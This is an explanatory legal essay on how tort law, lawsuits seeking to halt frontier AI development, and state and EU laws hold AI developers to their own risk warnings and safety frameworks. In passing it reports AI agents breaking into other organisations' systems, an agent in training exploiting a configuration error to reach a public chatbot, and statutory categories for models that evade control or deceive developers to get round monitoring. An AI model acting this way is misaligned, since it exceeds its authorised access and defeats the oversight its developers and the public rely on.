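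Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that releases a model with a large risk it can't control could be liable for the same reason. The developer's own warning would then be much better evidence than usual, because it would show that the developer knew the risk remained when it released the model. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone when the malfunction is obvious, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

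He thinks strict liability would discourage useful services. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicine doses might train its model to refuse such questions, even though most people ask them for good reasons. Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits the public, but a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to refuse those particular questions.

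Strict liability would also do little about a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes charging developers for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. Because the developer would pay punitive damages only if the smaller accident happened, the award would have to be $10 billion for the developer to bear that expected loss.

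A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, so a developer's published estimate could be worth billions of dollars to a plaintiff. Weil's awards would also have to overcome two objections. The award in this example would be a hundred times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The Court later held, in a case against Philip Morris, that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit.

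Weil also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Everyone else would then lose the warning that small accidents give. He would therefore allow these punitive damages only where the best way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in response to van der Merwe and colleagues, who thought tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, had more faith in liability for a time. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is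 hurt.

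## Can a court halt AI development because its developers call it dangerous?

Courts award damages only after someone has been hurt, which is little use against a disaster too large for any developer to pay for. A court can issue an injunction before any harm occurs. On November 12, 2026, four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading developers from building AI systems more capable than the ones they already have.

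### The San Francisco suit

The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. According to Boston 25 News, the plaintiffs cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's 2023 remark about "civilization destruction". They also cite Anthropic's sentence about insurance and OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face break-in as a warning shot. Common Dreams reports that they also cite people who resigned from AI companies, such as David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official. Robinson had warned a month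 earlier that the risks were much larger than a nuclear power station melting down.

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs claim the companies themselves assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extremely devastating outcomes, including everyone's death. But the best-known odds come from individuals, not the companies.

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model. People could still use today's ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

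Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the companies' formal answers were probably not due by early December. News outlets had reported no ruling by then.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

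California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the name, a plaintiff doesn't have to be a competitor. Lawyers say the UCL "borrows" other laws, because a business that breaks almost any law in the course of its work also commits an unlawful practice under the UCL. A private plaintiff can then ask for an injunction or the money the business took from her, but not for damages.

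According to Athrappully, the groups rely on three California policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance harms health or interferes with the use of property across a whole community. If the companies haven't broken a specific law, the plaintiffs could still argue that their conduct is "unfair" because it conflicts with a policy the legislature has adopted. California courts disagree about how to test for unfairness.

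The groups must also show that they have standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Boston 25 News reports that the groups claim they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers from each company's models.

California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that this could count as a loss of money or property if the work responded to a threat to the association's mission, but that the cost of the lawsuit itself did not count. In a 2024 case about abortion pills, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group cannot create standing in federal court by spending money to oppose something.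 The AI plaintiffs therefore have good reason to prefer a state court.

Heat Initiative probably has a better claim to standing than the Alliance for Secure AI. If a children's safety group moves staff from its usual campaigns to work on escaped AI agents, it has plainly diverted them. A group founded to campaign about AI would have to explain what else those staff would have been doing. The case could usually go ahead even if only one of the four plaintiffs has standing. But the companies may argue that the spending responded to news about AI in general rather than to anything a particular defendant did.

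### Do the warnings show that anyone broke the law?

Platkin argues that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe in any respect, according to Orlando Advocate, which reposted the groups' press release. This is too broad, because companies lawfully sell motorcycles, chainsaws and chemotherapy drugs that they know to be dangerous. The plaintiffs still need to show that the companies did something unlawful.

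The companies' knowledge of the danger matters most in a public nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was hazardous. The government had to prove what the companies knew decades earlier, while a plaintiff suing AI companies can start with their press releases as evidence of what they knew.

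But lead paint was already on the walls of children's homes, and the court relied on the companies' promotion of that particular use. AI companies don't advertise their models for attacking hospitals. The non-profits would have to persuade the court that building a more capable model is itself a substantial and unreasonable interference with public safety. They can point out that some American courts have treated gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it exploded. But the danger of gunpowder was easier to establish, because a judge could find out how much was stored and everyone agreed about what it does.

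The claim about unauthorised access depends much more on the incidents than on the warnings. It is strongest against OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both admitted that their agents entered other organisations' systems. But California's main computer crime statute generally punishes people who *knowingly* access a system without permission. The plaintiffs also cite a rule that stops OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents acted autonomously, but this doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The plaintiffs' case is stronger for the period after May, because an OpenAI team had by then seen an agent on the internet.

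### Is the harm close enough?

A California judge deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and compares the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A very strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

Judge Richard Posner put a similar idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a federal case that does not bind California's courts. A judge should grant the injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd. P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and Hd is the harm from wrongly granting it.

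This formula gives strange results when the possible harm is extinction. Suppose a year's freeze would cost $1 trillion and remove a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, that risk is an expected loss of $8 trillion, so the plaintiffs should get their injunction if they have more than a one-in-nine chance of winning. If the freeze would remove a 1% chance of extinction, they would need only about a one-in-800 chance. Under this formula, almost anyone who could describe a plausible route to human extinction could close down an industry until trial.

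Courts avoid this result by requiring evidence that the harm is likely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for an injunction before trial. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared that fuel tanks at a nearby Orange County airport would explode, holding that fear of a future injury was not enough by itself.

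In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear did not give them standing to sue.

The AI plaintiffs have one great advantage over the men who sued over the collider, because a judge can't easily dismiss a fear as eccentric when the defendant's chief executive shares it. Some of the people who run AI companies say their work could be catastrophic, whereas the physicists who ran the collider said it was safe.

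Some of these people also think the danger is close. Amodei's warning about the internet covers a period that begins in March 2027. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, said in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that he also thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The companies would reply that these forecasts are contested and that a "meaningful" risk could still be small. But the plaintiffs could reasonably say that better evidence of an unprecedented danger will come only when it is too late to use it.

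Even if the judge agreed, the four non-profits would normally have to post a bond. California courts must generally require one from a private plaintiff who wins an injunction before trial, to compensate the defendants if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. The judge would set the amount, but the non-profits could not afford anything close to what a wrongful freeze might cost.

### What would the order forbid?

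A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, so the court must state clearly what the order prohibits. A ban on "more capable" models would be hard to apply. A new model might be better than the old one at chemistry and worse at programming. An old model might become much more capable when engineers give it better tools. A developer also can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until after training, and the training itself might break the order.

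A judge could instead limit the amount of computing a company uses to train a model. Computing is easier to measure, and California's AI safety law already uses such a threshold to define frontier models. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would restrict capabilities less each year. The judge could appoint an expert to supervise the companies, as judges have done for prisons and schools, though the expert would need access to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

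The freeze would also treat the defendants unequally. Each company would have to stop at its current level, so whichever is ahead would stay ahead until the order ended. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue, so the defendants would argue that the order might do little to reduce the danger.

The plaintiffs' evidence fits poorly with the order they want. The break-ins are their best proof that a company broke the law, but the agents responsible were mostly existing models, which the order would let the companies keep using. The freeze makes much more sense as a response to the warnings, which are mainly about more capable models. A judge convinced only by the break-ins would probably choose a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on computers that can reach the internet. Anthropic has already cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

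### Should a judge decide?

California courts can refuse to hear a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if it would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy or do a regulator's job. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court declined to use the UCL to decide how a health insurer should share financial risk with the organisations that provided care. Deciding how capable AI should become seems at least as far from a judge's ordinary work as deciding how to share that risk.

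In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A court order halting AI development at all five companies would go further than the bill Newsom vetoed.

The plaintiffs can reasonably point out that the legislature wrote the UCL broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of misconduct, and that California's Supreme Court has held that a practice can violate the UCL even if no legislature has banned it. Federal politicians have done little to fill the gap in legislation. According to Athrappully, the accord on AI standards that President Trump signed with technology executives in late September is voluntary.

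A court can accept much of a plaintiff's evidence and still refuse to act, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Juliana v. United States* (2020). Twenty-one young people sued to make the federal government draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. The court accepted that the government had long understood the dangers of climate change, but two of the three judges held that courts could not design or supervise such a plan. California's courts have somewhat broader powers than federal ones, and the AI plaintiffs are asking for a prohibition rather than a national energy policy. I would still be surprised if a California judge granted the full freeze.

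### Florida takes OpenAI at its word

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, after the state examined ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes an 83-page complaint that includes claims of negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September.

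On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists several other requests, such as a ban on offering ChatGPT to children in Florida. A judge could grant some of those without deciding whether AI might destroy civilisation.

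The motion makes unusually direct use of a company's warnings. Altman had told the UN Security Council a week earlier that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had "publicly endorsed" the injunction and that AI companies had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that the Sirens can't lure him to his death.

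Altman's statements show that he recognises the danger, but they are not consent to this order. He had not asked a Florida judge to restrain OpenAI while its competitors carried on. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it pointless to slow down alone. Altman's statements may nevertheless embarrass OpenAI if it calls outside oversight unreasonable.

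OpenAI had already paused all training of its most capable models, along with their testing and tool use, when Uthmeier filed his motion. It did so after an agent in training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. This was the company's second pause in less than three months. During the pause, OpenAI directed teams of agents to try to escape from its systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on October 1, three days after the motion and 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

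OpenAI can cite the pause to argue that it stops when it finds a problem and doesn't need a judge to make it do so. Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to start again. The pause also weakens any argument that a court could not define a halt to training, because OpenAI defined one for its own staff.

Uthmeier faces an easier legal test than the non-profits do. He argues that Florida's consumer protection law requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to the injunction, and that he can do this by showing he is likely to win. But the provision he cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could control model development elsewhere. This is less of a problem for the San Francisco court, since most of the defendants have their headquarters nearby. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

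### Eight more states

In August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed an "imminent risk". On October 14, the Attorneys General of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Six of these eight had signed the August letter.

These cases are mostly about people whom ChatGPT has allegedly already harmed. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. Here, a state can contrast OpenAI's warnings with its advertising to argue that the advertising was deceptive. Montana's attorney general also uses the warnings to suggest that the danger was foreseeable. Common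 Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes him as writing that even Altman had warned of "human extinction". OpenAI replied that it has built better protections for young users than many of its competitors.

The states want financial penalties and changes to ChatGPT. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment in a very capable system, so the condition could become a permanent ban if a judge read it literally.

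Public nuisance claims can succeed against technology companies. In August 2026, New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, on top of $375 million in penalties. But that case concerned harm from products already in use. If the states win against OpenAI, they are more likely to get money and changes to ChatGPT than control over what the company builds next. By early December, news outlets had reported no decision in any of the eight cases.

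### Earlier attempts

People were quoting Altman against OpenAI well before 2026. In June 2023, sixteen people filed a class action against the company in federal court in San Francisco, mainly over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT. Courthouse News reports that their complaint included Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The plaintiffs asked the court for a temporary freeze on commercial access and further development until OpenAI set up an independent council to approve uses of its products, among other things.

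They withdrew the case that September, before the judge had ruled on their claims. By then, other plaintiffs had filed a very similar suit. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed their complaint in May 2024, criticising its length and its many policy grievances, which he thought unsuitable for a federal court to resolve. He allowed them to file a clearer complaint, and wanted it to identify what OpenAI had done to them and which law it had broken. He did not decide that AI was safe, or that a developer's warnings could never matter.

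In 2025 Tam Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI to make it adopt stronger safeguards. In his Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he argued for a moral and legal obligation to proceed with appropriate caution. He quoted Google's head, Sundar Pichai, who had called AI more profound than electricity or fire. This claim about AI's importance is much weaker evidence of danger than the statements available a year later. Hunt's suit did not stop OpenAI from training and releasing new models.

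## Which laws hold a company to its published risk assessments and safety promises?

New laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and each state's attorney general can seek a financial penalty from a developer that doesn't follow its own. When Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. No American statute, including these three, defines how much risk from an AI model is too much.

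### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models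 it uses internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
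- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, which leaves out some of the dangers developers warn about. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step as it shuts down every hospital computer in a city, and 60 patients die. The attack would probably fall outside the definition because a human oversaw it, the model obeyed its user, and nobody used a listed weapon. Yet Anthropic has warned investors that people could use its models for "infrastructure attacks".

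New York's legislature initially went further than California's. Its RAISE Act, passed in 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they had promised. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill was too vague and signed it after legislators agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban and largely copies California's SB 53. But it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

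Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

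| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
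| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million.

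### Which incidents must a developer report?

The three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

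SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category might apply. OpenAI could argue that its agents evaded its controls without deceiving it. It might also rely on an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, though California could answer that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. If the category did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident when one of its teams saw the message board in late May, its report was due by mid-June. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

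Federal law has separate rules for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but they mostly apply to the organisation under attack. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to 2026. Under the proposal, covered organisations in 16 sectors would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

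Large AI developers would probably be covered too. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the proposal covers most companies in these sectors that are too big to count as small businesses. But a developer would have to report only incidents that affected its own systems or operations. If Claude broke into a waterworks, the waterworks would have to report the attack, and Anthropic generally would not. Industry-specific rules work in much the same way. Banks, for example, must notify their regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

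This arrangement makes sense for ordinary hacking, where the victim usually knows more than anyone except the hacker. With an AI agent, the developer may have a full record of what the agent did, while the waterworks may not know that an AI was involved.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

California and Illinois protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may report her concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses "a specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. If she shows in a California court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

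These new whistleblower protections would have done little for the people who gave the best-known warnings of 2026. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, which is probably not a covered job, and he resigned before speaking out. Evan Hubinger's alignment work is closer to the definition of a covered job, but he posted his warning on X, and the protections don't cover public statements. Other whistleblower laws may still help employees in their position.

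Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors would then find it harder to say they hadn't been told about a danger.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview, a blog post or a prospectus, because it isn't limited to official reports. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that an investor lost money or that a customer believed the statement. New York and Illinois have adopted the same ban.

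The late amendments to SB 53 added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says a model is safe without having asked for the test results acts in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction would be easier to defend, because he presented it as his own opinion.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, objects that the ban encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is a fair objection about interviews and essays. But a large developer can't avoid the subject altogether, because it must publish its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

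### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies to less powerful models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the EU threshold is under review. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for systemic risk, which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety or society as a whole.

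Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* lists the duties of such a model's developer, which include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, securing the model against cyberattacks, and reporting serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

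The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets each company write its own framework, divide risks into tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the company must justify these choices, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art". The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must assess whether it has followed the framework, and record and explain any failures to do so.

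For each systemic risk with defined tiers, the code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office these forecasts of dangerous capabilities, whereas Dario Amodei chose to publish his prediction that agents might soon be able to seize the internet.

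European developers' duties also extend further into critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that a company must report when its model causes, or is reasonably suspected of causing, a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. If the disruption is irreversible, the company has two days to report it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), less severe incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days, and the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem. In Europe, a company could therefore have to report its model's role in an attack on a city's hospitals even if a criminal directed every step. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report.

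The EU imposes separate and stricter duties on AI that helps run critical infrastructure, as opposed to models that might attack it. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

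The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office can therefore ask about a danger that a company hasn't published, whereas an American attorney general enforcing a framework has to start from what the company wrote.

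### Companies write their own standards

The main weakness of the state laws is that each developer largely sets its own obligations. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that promises to withhold any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon risks a penalty if it releases one, while a developer that promises only to "consider" additional safeguards may not. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its framework, but they won't have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

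A developer is also the first to interpret its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity will often give a company a reasonable defence when it is accused of breaking its promises.

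Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can change its promises. The 2023 version defined several AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It set out safeguards for each level and tied the company's commitment to pause to these levels. An outsider could in principle have checked this promise by comparing a model's level with its safeguards.

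Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026 and introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. The company said it would still delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement, and the first would not be met if its leaders thought a competitor was ahead.

SB 53 was already in force by then, but it didn't prevent the change. A large developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic might not have needed to do that, because in December 2025 it had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California could argue that the policy also meets the law's definition of a framework, since it sets out procedures for assessing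 and mitigating catastrophic risks. If a court disagreed, the state could penalise Anthropic for misleading statements about the policy but not simply for failing to follow it.

### METR and the August risk report

The risk reports do give outsiders claims to check. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. METR, the research organisation that had also examined the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed the report and concluded in November that it had understated how much AI research at Anthropic was accelerating.

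After seeing internal company data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

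Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before the full acceleration had arrived. This explains why some news reports said that it "may soon" get there.

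The August report probably didn't break SB 53. To win a penalty, California's attorney general would have to show that the report was materially misleading about catastrophic risk or how Anthropic managed it. Faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the law, though it could leave the company less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Anthropic could also argue that its assessment was honest and reasonable given what it knew then, since METR's estimate covered the period up to October. The state would have a much better case if Anthropic had ignored internal data that already showed the acceleration when it wrote the report.

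Anthropic's November 10 statement is unlikely to create new duties by itself. If the company's SB 53 framework requires particular safeguards at the same threshold, California could penalise the company for failing to apply them. The state could not use SB 53 to demand safeguards that the framework doesn't mention.

### When is a broken promise deceptive?

Consumer protection law applies whether or not a company has a safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled FTC allegations that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to keep them. The FTC could check that promise by trying to save a message.

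On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that is much harder to check. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times, he wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He said he was stating this "unequivocally" and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

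The firmly worded pledge doesn't specify what counts as safe, how confident Anthropic must be or who decides. If Anthropic released a model that caused a disaster, the company could say it had been confident but wrong. Courts often treat such general assurances as puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The Ninth Circuit held in 2017 that investors could not sue Hewlett-Packard over an ethics code its chief executive had violated, because the code expressed aspirations.

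The pledge could still be deceptive if evidence showed that Anthropic had acted against its own judgement. Suppose its safety team wrote that it was not confident in a model, and executives released the model anyway to meet a sales target. A court could find that Anthropic had lacked the confidence it promised to have, or had given in to business pressure, without defining "safe". The release would also help prove that Amodei had not meant the pledge when he made it, particularly if executives had already planned to override the safety team.

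The 2023 commitment to pause would have been easier to enforce because it tied particular safeguards to particular levels of danger. If Anthropic had released a model without the required safeguards, a business that had chosen Claude because of the policy could have been misled. A customer who signed up after February 2026 would have no such complaint, because Anthropic had publicly announced the change.

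AI companies might argue that an essay about humanity's future is not advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that state laws against false advertising could apply to Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories, because Nike made factual claims about its own operations that could influence customers. A claim about how Anthropic tests Claude resembles Nike's statements more closely than a prediction about superintelligence does.

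### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The commission's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI were part of an investigation that began in the summer of 2026. They reportedly covered privacy policies as well as safety. In October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Still, Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force the company to change how it designs its models.

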